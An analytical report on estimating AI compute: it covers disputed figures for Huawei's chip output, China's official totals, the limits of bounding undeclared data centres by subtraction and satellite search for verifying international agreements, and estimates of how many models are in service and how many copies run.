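Analysts disagree by a factor of five about how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025. In June of that year Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; also reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025).

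Most private estimates are much higher. *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (TechNode, 2025) reports a forecast by the bank Mizuho. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the research firm SemiAnalysis's figures. *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* (The Decoder) reports the market research firm IDC's count of shipments, made after the year had ended. The Wire China describes a forecast that Nvidia gave the US government.

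| Source | Huawei chips, 2025 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | production capacity, without further definition |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | forecast shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend chips from Chinese and Taiwanese silicon, 653,000 of them 910Cs |
| IDC | 812,000 | AI chips shipped |
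| Nvidia | 1 million | forecast sales of AI chips |

Foreign parts may explain much of the gap. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei violated export controls to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the silicon pieces that do the calculations, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A 910C needs two dies and a 910B needs one, so their figure for 2025 would require about 1.46 million dies. Huawei's 507,000 chips of 2024, mostly 910Bs, would have required somewhat more than half a million. The TSMC dies could have covered both years, even after some losses in assembly. Kessler could therefore have been right about how much Chinese factories could make but wrong by a factor of four about how much Huawei delivered.

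Patel and colleagues would probably reject even that defence of his number. They expected SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, to produce enough in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They thought the real limit was high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to the dies.

Memory supply gives an independent upper limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million foreign memory stacks by the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that 80% of chips survive assembly. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so Huawei could have made at most about 1.04 million of them. A 910B needs half as much memory, so Nvidia's forecast of a million chips was possible but close to the limit, while 800,000 is well below it. Smuggled memory would raise the limit somewhat.

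The three figures around 800,000 may not be independent, because Epoch AI compiles its data on Huawei's chip sales from outside analysts. IDC's count is more likely to be independent, but it may include weaker cards. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, about four times the number of H20s that could have shipped before the ban according to Epoch AI's data. DIGITIMES (2026) expected Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies they shipped about 900,000 in total in 2025, compared with IDC's count of 1.65 million. If Huawei made half to three quarters of the 900,000, its output was between 450,000 and 675,000.

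The sources of the lowest and highest figures both had an interest in them. A low number suggests that the Commerce Department's export controls work, and a high one supports Nvidia's argument that banning its chips only helps a competitor. However, Kessler warned Congress not to take comfort in his figure. Based on the memory and dies, the most plausible central estimate is 800,000, with a range from about 450,000 to 1 million.

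The dispute affects the estimate for Chinese-made chips more than the estimate for China's total. Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 comes to about 550,000 H100e at Zakaria's conversion rates. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in the same proportions, the Chinese-made part of Zakaria's estimate would fall from 904,000 to about 490,000 H100e, below the lower end of its interval. The total would fall from 2.8 million to 2.4 million H100e.

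Counting chips will also become less useful as Huawei changes its products. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but half of them would be a model without high-bandwidth memory. The total capacity of the chips made would rise by only about 60%, to 880,000 H100e.

### China's official figure

China's official total is a better check on the chips inside the country because it doesn't rely on Western analysts. AI computing capacity reached 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and specifies 16-bit operations. If the end-of-2025 figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

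Zakaria estimates that there are 1.8 million H100e of chips inside China, or 1.36 million without the smuggled ones. The official figure is within 20% of both, so it matches reasonably well whether or not Chinese data centres report their smuggled chips. It is well below the 2.8 million that Corvino gives as China's chip stock.

Older official figures can't be converted in the same way. A Chinese government plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a target of more than 300 exaflops of computing capacity by 2025, 35% of it for AI. The AI share is 105 exaflops, or about 106,000 H100e if the operations are 16-bit. But China had already bought about 116,000 H800s by late 2023, each as fast as an H100 at 16-bit operations, so the planners were probably counting slower, more precise operations.

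The growth in the official figure is harder to explain. A vice-minister of industry announced the 788 exaflops as the total at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The total doubled by the end of the year, when IDC had forecast it would be 1,037 exaflops. It then grew by just 37% in the next six months.

The increase of 802 exaflops between June and December is about 810,000 H100e. Huawei's output for all of 2025 and Epoch AI's median estimate of that year's smuggling total about 1.03 million. Even with legal imports and other Chinese chips added, most of the year's supply would have had to go into service in the second half to account for the increase. The June figure came from the industry ministry and the December figure from the National Data Administration, so the two agencies may have counted different facilities. If they did, the close match with Zakaria's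 estimate is partly luck.

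## Bounding undeclared data centres by subtraction

China's official total covers only the facilities that its agencies count. Governments checking whether another country is keeping to an agreement on AI would also want to know how much compute could be in data centres that nobody has declared. They can't count such sites directly, but they can set a limit on what the sites hold:

undeclared compute ≤ all compute produced − compute traced to known owners

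A few companies design almost all AI chips, so subtracting the number known owners bought from the number these companies sold gives the most that unknown owners could have. This residual is a valid upper limit only if both totals are right and the known owners aren't running undeclared sites themselves.

### The published bound

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies this method to Epoch AI's ownership data. Subtracting the 15.7 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI traced to a named company from the 20.2 million worldwide leaves about 4.5 million, of which 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

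The figures are almost certainly in H100e, although they are described as chips. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and 71% of 20.2 million is 14.3 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for xAI (0.55 million H100e) and the cloud company CoreWeave (0.85 million) gives 15.7 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also puts Google's 5 million H100e at roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The unit matters to inspectors looking for physical chips, because a million H100e could be about 400,000 Blackwells or 6.7 million H20s.

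A limit of a million H100e only rules out a secret site larger than roughly the biggest known one, Colossus 2, which has 1.11 million. Such a site would need around a gigawatt of power, so analysts could probably find it without subtraction. The residual is more useful as a limit on all hidden sites together. A million H100e would be enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 each.

### What the residual contains

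Much of the compute in the residual probably has ordinary owners. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but its documentation gives enough evidence for a rough one:

- "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's marketing term for national AI projects outside the United States, made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia sold roughly 9 million H100e that year, so these projects bought about 1.35 million.
- CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. Those 15 companies would then have at most about 0.85 million H100e.
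- Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Owners outside China that Epoch AI doesn't name | 3.36 million |
| Less sovereign AI projects | 1.35 million |
| Less the next 15 AI clouds | 0.85 million |
| Less Tesla | 0.12 million |
| Left over | about 1.0 million |

Smaller clouds own many of the sovereign projects, so the table probably subtracts some chips twice. If the two groups overlapped completely, about 1.9 million H100e would be left over. This remainder includes national laboratories, companies that buy their own chips, and probably most smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of one million is therefore a reasonable guess at how much compute is hard to trace, but the true amount could be higher, since the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling alone is 1.6 million H100e.

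The Chinese part of the residual is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI assigns the 1.12 million H100e to Chinese customers as a group, without naming companies. That is enough to compare countries, but inspectors verifying an agreement with China would have no list of owners to visit. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips gives about 1.8 million H100e in Chinese hands without a named owner, more than Koopmanschap and Barten allow for the whole world.

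Knowing the owner also doesn't tell inspectors where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large US sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by late 2025. Epoch AI has since located many more sites, but the world's stock of compute has grown so fast that the amount without a known location has also increased.

| Date | World total, H100e | At located sites | Elsewhere |
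|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 15 million | 2.5 million | 12.5 million |
| March 2026 | 20.2 million | 5.2 million | 15 million |
| Late November 2026 | about 33 million | about 15 million | about 18 million |

The last row is very uncertain because it depends on Epoch AI's rough estimate of how much of the world's compute is at the sites it tracks. The compute elsewhere could be between 4 million and 35 million H100e.

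### Why the difference is fragile

Subtracting one large number from another removes most of the quantity but keeps the errors. A 10% error in the total of 20.2 million is 2 million, or 45% of the residual. The traced part has its own error, and the two combine as follows:

(error in residual)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*

Here *a* is the error in the total, *b* is the error in the traced part, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If both figures have 90% intervals of ±10%, *a* is 2.02 million and *b* is 1.57 million.

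| Correlation between the errors | 90% interval for the residual, H100e |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9–7.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.7–6.3 million |
| 1 | 4.0–5.0 million |

The errors in Epoch AI's two figures are probably strongly correlated, because it calculates most owners' holdings by dividing up its estimate of Nvidia's sales. If that estimate is 10% too high, the holdings and the residual will both be roughly 10% too high. The residual then depends mainly on how Epoch AI divides the sales. For one quarter, Nvidia said its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI used 53%. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e in total, so an error of four percentage points across those sales would raise or lower the residual by half a million H100e.

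A minor assumption can noticeably change the residual. Epoch AI assumes that the largest buyers get a discount of 5 to 10%, which gives them 3 to 6% more chips for their money than the average price would imply. These companies own about 60% of Nvidia's compute. Raising the assumed discount from 5% to 10% changes the residual by more than 200,000 H100e, enough for over 20 clusters of 10,000 H100e each.

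Tracing more chips makes the residual smaller without making the total more accurate. Suppose reliable records identified the owners of all but a million H100e. With a 10% error in the total, the residual could be anything from zero to 3 million. Analysts would need to know the world total to within 1% to estimate the residual to within 200,000. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales, the best-documented part of the total, differed from Nvidia's own count by about 7%.

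Spreadsheet mistakes can matter as much as uncertain inputs. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not properly subtracted them from its "Other" category. This inflated both the category and the world total by around 1 million H100e. That was only about 5% of the total, but it would be 22% of a 4.5 million residual, and it is as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's allowance for unaccounted chips. Their paper appeared three months later, so it probably uses the corrected data. A Monte Carlo simulation wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because it varies the inputs but not the formulas.

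The two totals also have to count chips at the same stage. You's analysis of the leading AI labs estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. Subtracting running chips from sold chips would leave a residual of 4 million H100e, almost as large as the real one, all of it chips in transit or awaiting installation.

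Epoch AI's total includes retired chips, which makes the residual too large, and omits some chip designers, which can make it too small. The omission matters more for a ceiling, since a hidden site could use those designers' chips.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar subtraction to check for missing uranium and plutonium:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

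With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero. Measurements are never perfect, so inspectors compare the answer with its expected measurement error before treating it as a sign of theft. For a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium that passes through.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how the comparison works. In January 2003, the Japanese government reported a shortfall of 206 kg, about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium that the plant had separated since 1977. It later cut the figure to 59 kg, mainly because more plutonium than recorded had gone into waste and some had decayed. With an expected error of 1%, or 69 kg, the first figure was about three times the expected error and the revised one was within it. However, the IAEA uses 8 kg as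 the approximate amount needed for one bomb, so even a shortfall within the expected error could hide enough plutonium for several bombs.

The same test is discouraging for AI chips. If the errors in the two totals are independent, the residual has a 90% interval of ±2.6 million H100e, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6 million. A residual of 1 million would therefore be indistinguishable from zero.

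Inspectors should expect a shortfall close to zero at a nuclear plant whose operator reports honestly. The compute residual, however, would include millions of H100e even if nobody were hiding chips, because most chip owners don't have to declare anything. If an agreement required every owner to declare its chips, the expected residual would be much smaller, and an unexplained gap would be stronger evidence of hidden chips.

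### Looking for the buildings

The residual gives an upper bound on any hidden compute but not its location, so inspectors would also have to search for sites. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A building for that many chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it usually has large cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with large towers stands out. A site of about 1 MW can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. Deliberate concealment weakens all of these signals, and Koopmanschap and Barten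 say it makes hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e impossible to rule out.

A search would also turn up many legitimate data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW (70% interval). If the uncertainty is lognormal, the median is about 670 and the 90% interval is roughly 220 to 2,000. The estimate is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese facilities, and it predates most of the recent AI construction. Epoch AI's catalogue lists 99 AI sites totalling 20.4 GW, an average of about 206 MW, but it can't replace the older estimate because it leaves out ordinary data centres.

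Satellite images can't easily show which of these buildings contain AI chips. Electricity records can't easily show this either, because cryptocurrency mining sites use power around the clock, much as AI data centres do. The US government has identified 137 such mining sites, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

The evidence that satellites can detect data centres above 10 MW comes mainly from one classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, since a classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. A perfect score above 10 MW is also convincing only if the sample is large. Even a classifier that misses nearly 10% of such sites in general could find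 all the sites in a sample of 30. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on a single analysis.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a very good classifier raises mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, 10 of which are undeclared data centres, and a classifier recognises 95% of data centres and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings.

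| | Buildings | Flagged by the classifier | Still suspect after a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centres | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Other buildings | 99,990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of suspects that are real | | about 1% | about 47% |

After the first check, inspectors would have to visit about 106 buildings for each hidden data centre they found. The classifier would flag about 1,000 buildings even if the country had no hidden data centres, so a long list of suspected sites is not evidence of cheating.

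The second check in the table is as accurate as the first, but it helps that much only if its errors are independent of the first's, and in practice they might not be. For example, a cryptocurrency mine that looked like a data centre from above would probably also pass a check of electricity records. If a fifth of the false alarms passed the second check, about 200 ordinary buildings would remain and only 4% of the suspects would be real data centres.

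A better classifier could also solve the problem, but its accuracy would be hard to prove. For half of the flagged buildings to be real data centres after one check, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary building in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, its developers would have to test it on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm.

A national residual could help inspectors interpret the list of flagged buildings. If a country had at most 100,000 H100e unaccounted for, no more than ten of those buildings could hold 10,000 each. But a limit that tight would require much better records than Epoch AI's public data.

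### Tracking chips instead

These problems are a good reason to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to "hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They regard satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

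Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before tracking began. If the world stock grew 2.5-fold a year, an old residual of 4.5 million H100e would shrink from 22% of the total to 9% after one year and 1.4% after three. If an agreement also stopped chip production, the old chips would remain a large share of the total. Without tracking, the residual grows with the stock. If it stayed at 22%, it would have reached about 7 million H100e by September 2026, when roughly 32 million had been sold.

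## Estimating how many models are in service and how many copies run

A limit on chips also limits what can run on them, but very different deployments can fit within it. The same thousand chips could serve one large model to a few hundred people at high speed, or several small models to hundreds of thousands of people. Governments that want to know how widely AI is deployed therefore also need to estimate how many different models are in service and how many copies of them are running.

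### What counts as one model

A count of AI models can come to a few dozen or a few million, depending on what the analyst includes:

- Base models are the ones a developer trains from scratch. Few companies can afford to train a large one.
- Versions are updates that the developer has trained further, sometimes under the same name.
- Fine-tuned derivatives are models that someone has adapted from a base model with a little extra training. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, many of them derivatives of a few popular ones.
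- Services are the products people use. One chatbot may pass questions to several models, and one model may be behind hundreds of products.
- Internal models run only inside the company that made them.

A regulator whose rules depend on training compute needs a count of base models. Someone tracing a security flaw also needs to count the derivatives, because they may have inherited the flaw. Even a careful list can lead to double counting. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has separate columns for a model, its display name and its versions, and it lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the display name "Gemini 3 Pro Preview". An analyst who merged that table with another list by name could easily count the model twice.

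Outsiders can't count internal models, so any count of announced models is a lower bound on the number that exist. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic was developing its models. Anthropic had shown METR test scores for unreleased models but redacted much of the published report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public therefore knows that such models exist, but not how many. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence on how far companies have automated AI research also depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

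### Estimating training compute

Analysts usually rank base models by training compute, which they can estimate in two ways. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives an example of a training run that OpenAI could have done in 2024, using 100,000 H100s for four months. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and four months is about 10.5 million seconds, so at peak speed the chips would do about 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, meaning that the chips average 30% of their peak speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

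The other way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, or weights, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

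If a developer discloses enough, an analyst can check the two methods against each other. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by 6, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, so the two figures agree if utilisation was 33%, which is plausible.

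V3 also shows how badly the second formula can go wrong. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token. An analyst who put all 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That would put V3 above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though it is well below it.

Most leading developers disclose neither their hardware nor the size of their models. Epoch AI could only place the active parameters of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, between 50 billion and 300 billion, a factor of about 2.4 on either side of the geometric midpoint. If we also knew the number of training tokens only to within a factor of 2, we would know the training compute to within a factor of about 3.

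The result also depends on which work counts as training. Pre-training is the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then improves its reasoning and behaviour, and developers use existing models to write synthetic training data. Dean guesses that OpenAI spent 24% of its compute on pre-training in 2024, 16% on post-training and 20% on synthetic data. Suppose one model's training followed the same proportions and its pre-training took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding post-training would raise the total to 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding synthetic data as well would raise it to 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the line.

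### Counting models above a line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. About two a month appeared during 2024. If that pace continued, the count would be around 65 by the end of 2026. This estimate is probably too low, because developers have far more compute than they had in 2024.

Errors in training compute affect such a count most when many models are close to the threshold. Suppose an analyst estimates a model's training compute at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to within a factor of 2. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the model has a 30% chance of being above a threshold of 10²⁵. With ten such models, the analyst would count none of them but should expect about three to be above it. Adding up the probabilities is therefore better than counting the best estimates that exceed the threshold. The two methods give different answers whenever more models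 are just below the threshold than just above it, which is likely because smaller models are cheaper to train.

A shared error is worse, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. Suppose an analyst's hardware-based estimates for 100 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so that 50 are above 10²⁵. If the analyst assumed half the true utilisation for every model, each estimate is too low by a factor of 2, and 65 models are actually above 10²⁵.

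Training compute also sets a loose limit on the number of large models that a company might have kept to itself. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of an average of 250,000 H100s for training in 2024, equal to 100,000 chips all year. The two large jobs he describes would occupy about 54,000 of them on average. At 30% utilisation, the other 46,000 could do about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough to train more than 40 models just above 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI almost certainly trained fewer, since much of the time would have gone to smaller models and failed runs.

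### Open-weight models on exposed servers

Nobody has a record of who runs open-weight models, which anyone can download. But some people run them on their own servers and let anyone on the internet connect without a password. Security companies can find these servers by sending a short query to millions of internet addresses and recording which ones reply.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 distinct servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models. Their scans covered 293 days, so fewer servers than that were probably running at any one time. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the sightings, and many others appeared only once. A home computer whose internet address changes could also appear as several servers.

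The scans give a lower bound on the number of Ollama servers, but nobody has measured what share they detect. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so exposed servers are probably a small minority. If they make up 1% to 10% of the total, the core of 23,000 implies 230,000 to 2.3 million servers. The tenfold range comes entirely from the guessed share, which is the same weakness as in dividing smuggling cases by a detection rate.

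Applying the capture-recapture formula to two scans would estimate the number of exposed servers, including those that both scans missed. It would still leave out servers behind a firewall, because they can't appear in any scan.

The scans probably detect an even smaller share of open-weight computing. A hobbyist's machine with one graphics card counts as a server, while a cloud company running the same model on thousands of chips behind a login page doesn't appear. Some of the exposed machines may be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. A server that replies to a scan may also do nothing else that day, so the number of servers doesn't show how many copies are in use.

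### How many tokens OpenAI processes

For models that run in a company's own data centres, analysts can estimate how much text they process. In October 2025 Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, using GPT-5 as the example. One of its two methods works down from the chips:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 1.1 million H100e (0.8–1.4 million) |
| Share used for inference | about 44% |
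| Compute used for inference | 480,000 H100e |
| Arithmetic per day at peak 8-bit speed | 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilisation of peak speed | 5–30% |
| Arithmetic actually done per day | about 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Arithmetic per token | 100–600 billion FLOP |
| Tokens per day | 10–100 trillion |

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, which also has to adjust the parameters. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP by 600 billion FLOP per token gives 17 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds down to 10 trillion.

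Epoch AI's later estimates support the starting figure of 1.1 million H100e. Assuming steady growth between its estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the total would have been about 1.2 million at the end of September 2025.

The published range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it uses a single value for the arithmetic done per day. If we treat the ranges for total compute, utilisation and arithmetic per token as independent 90% intervals, the rule for combining them gives a central estimate of 41 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of about 11 to 150 trillion. Utilisation and arithmetic per token contribute almost equally to the uncertainty, and total compute adds very little.

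The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would have reached about 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumes an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. It then adds a quarter for the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

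The average message length is the weakest part of this estimate. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, much longer than a typical chatbot answer, so the figure must include hidden reasoning or earlier conversation that the model rereads. An average of 1,000 tokens would reduce the total to 5 trillion a day, and 10,000 would raise it to 50 trillion. Both averages are believable, so the message method could have matched almost any chip-based estimate.

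Epoch AI combines the methods as a mixture and gets a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Dean had earlier made a similar pair of estimates for 2024. He assumed that OpenAI served customers with an average of 75,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, and calculated about 2 trillion tokens a day. He checked this against a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating 100 billion words a day in February 2024, or about 133 billion tokens. Dean assumed that daily output tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, reaching 1.6 trillion tokens. He took 1 trillion as the year's average and doubled it to include input tokens, which also gave 2 trillion a day.

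The check is weaker than it looks. If growth was steady between Dean's figures, the year's average would be only about 0.5 trillion tokens written a day, and the second method would give about 1 trillion in total instead of 2 trillion. A twofold disagreement is still acceptable for a Fermi estimate, but both the tripling and the quadrupling were guesses.

### Token volumes that companies have disclosed

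OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, more than twice the 4 trillion that Epoch AI had allowed for. Using OpenAI's figure instead raises the message estimate from 20 trillion to about 25 trillion tokens a day, a small change compared with the uncertainty about message length.

Google has published a series of figures for its APIs. The first two in this table come from the Hindustan Times article *Sundar Pichai unveils strong Q2 results as Google pushes back*, and the last comes from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

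| Reported in 2026 | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter before July | over 16 billion | over 23 trillion |
| July | 22 billion | 32 trillion |
| October | nearly 32 billion | 46 trillion |

These figures can't be compared directly with Google's older disclosure of 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, because it covered Google's AI models in general, not just the APIs. It comes to about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI gives 35 trillion). Comparing it with the 46 trillion of October 2026 would suggest that Google's volume had grown by less than half in 15 months, even though the API volume alone had doubled in about six.

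Revenue offers another check on OpenAI's total. At Epoch AI's price of $10 per million GPT-5 output tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day would bring in $69 billion a year, about five times the $14 billion that Dean projected for OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The token estimate would fit that projection if OpenAI earned an average of $2 per million tokens, which is reasonable because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and developers usually charge less for input tokens.

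Token volumes appear to be growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds a widening gap between demand for tokens and the world's capacity to produce them. Google's API volume grew at a rate of about fourfold a year in 2026, while the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can serve the extra tokens for a while by using less computing per token. According to Hindustan Times, Google's growth came largely from its Flash models, which are faster and cheaper to run.

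The conversion from tokens to chips goes out of date quickly. Under Epoch AI's 2025 assumptions, serving Google's 46 trillion tokens a day would take about 540,000 H100e. If the average token now takes a third as much arithmetic, 180,000 would be enough.

### From tokens to running copies

An analyst can convert a token volume into an average number of running copies:

running copies = tokens written per second ÷ writing speed of one copy

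OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. Dean uses writing speeds of 45 and 100 tokens a second in different calculations, so 50 to 100 is a reasonable range. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of these tokens its models write rather than read. Dean assumes they wrote half in 2024, but an AI agent working through long documents or large programs may read ten or more tokens for each one it writes.

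| Share of the tokens that models write | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Copies at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 10% | 440,000 | 220,000 |

OpenAI was therefore probably running between 200,000 and 4 million copies on average in autumn 2025, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 19 trillion figure. The number would have been higher at busy times of day.

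The number of copies is also partly the operator's choice. A chip is most efficient when it generates the next token for many users at once, because it reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole group. But larger groups make each user wait longer. Dean works through the cases of very small and very large groups for a projected 2027 system of 1,000 specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters.

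To run as many copies as possible, the operator puts the whole model on each chip, where it takes up 5 of the 17.8 terabytes of memory. About 11 terabytes are available for the copies' working memory, which stores what each one has read and written. This fits 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 altogether, each writing 45 tokens a second. To run copies as fast as possible, the operator spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group, for a total of 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second.

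So the same chips can run 440 times as many copies in the slow arrangement as in the fast one. The fast arrangement also wastes capacity, producing 1.35 million tokens a second in total compared with nearly 20 million for the slow one. An official who hears that a data centre "can run 400,000 copies" should ask how fast each copy runs.

Longer tasks can also reduce the number of copies that fit on each chip. Dean assumes that each copy keeps an average of 20,000 tokens in its working memory, but an agent that has spent hours on a large project might need 200,000. Each chip would then have room for 44 copies instead of 440. An estimate based only on FLOP would miss this limit because the chip's arithmetic speed would be the same.

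A common shortcut is to assume that a developer will run a new model on the chips that trained it. The 100,000 H100s in Dean's training example deliver about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, they could process 50 to 300 million tokens a second, enough for 1 to 6 million copies, each running at 50 tokens a second. Inference usually has lower utilisation than training, which would reduce these numbers, but it can also use less precise arithmetic, which would raise them.

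The shortcut is convenient because often only training compute is known. But it has limited scope, since a successful developer could rent more chips or move its whole fleet to inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's entire stock was 2.3 times what it used for inference. If a model's weights leaked, the relevant limit would be the world's stock of chips. The roughly 32 million H100e sold by September 2026 are 67 times OpenAI's inference fleet of a year earlier. Analysts who assume different owners for the chips can easily reach estimates that differ a hundredfold.

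### Why the number of "digital workers" is so uncertain

Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI's models could do by converting tokens into "human-equivalent digital workers". Its median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the models can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

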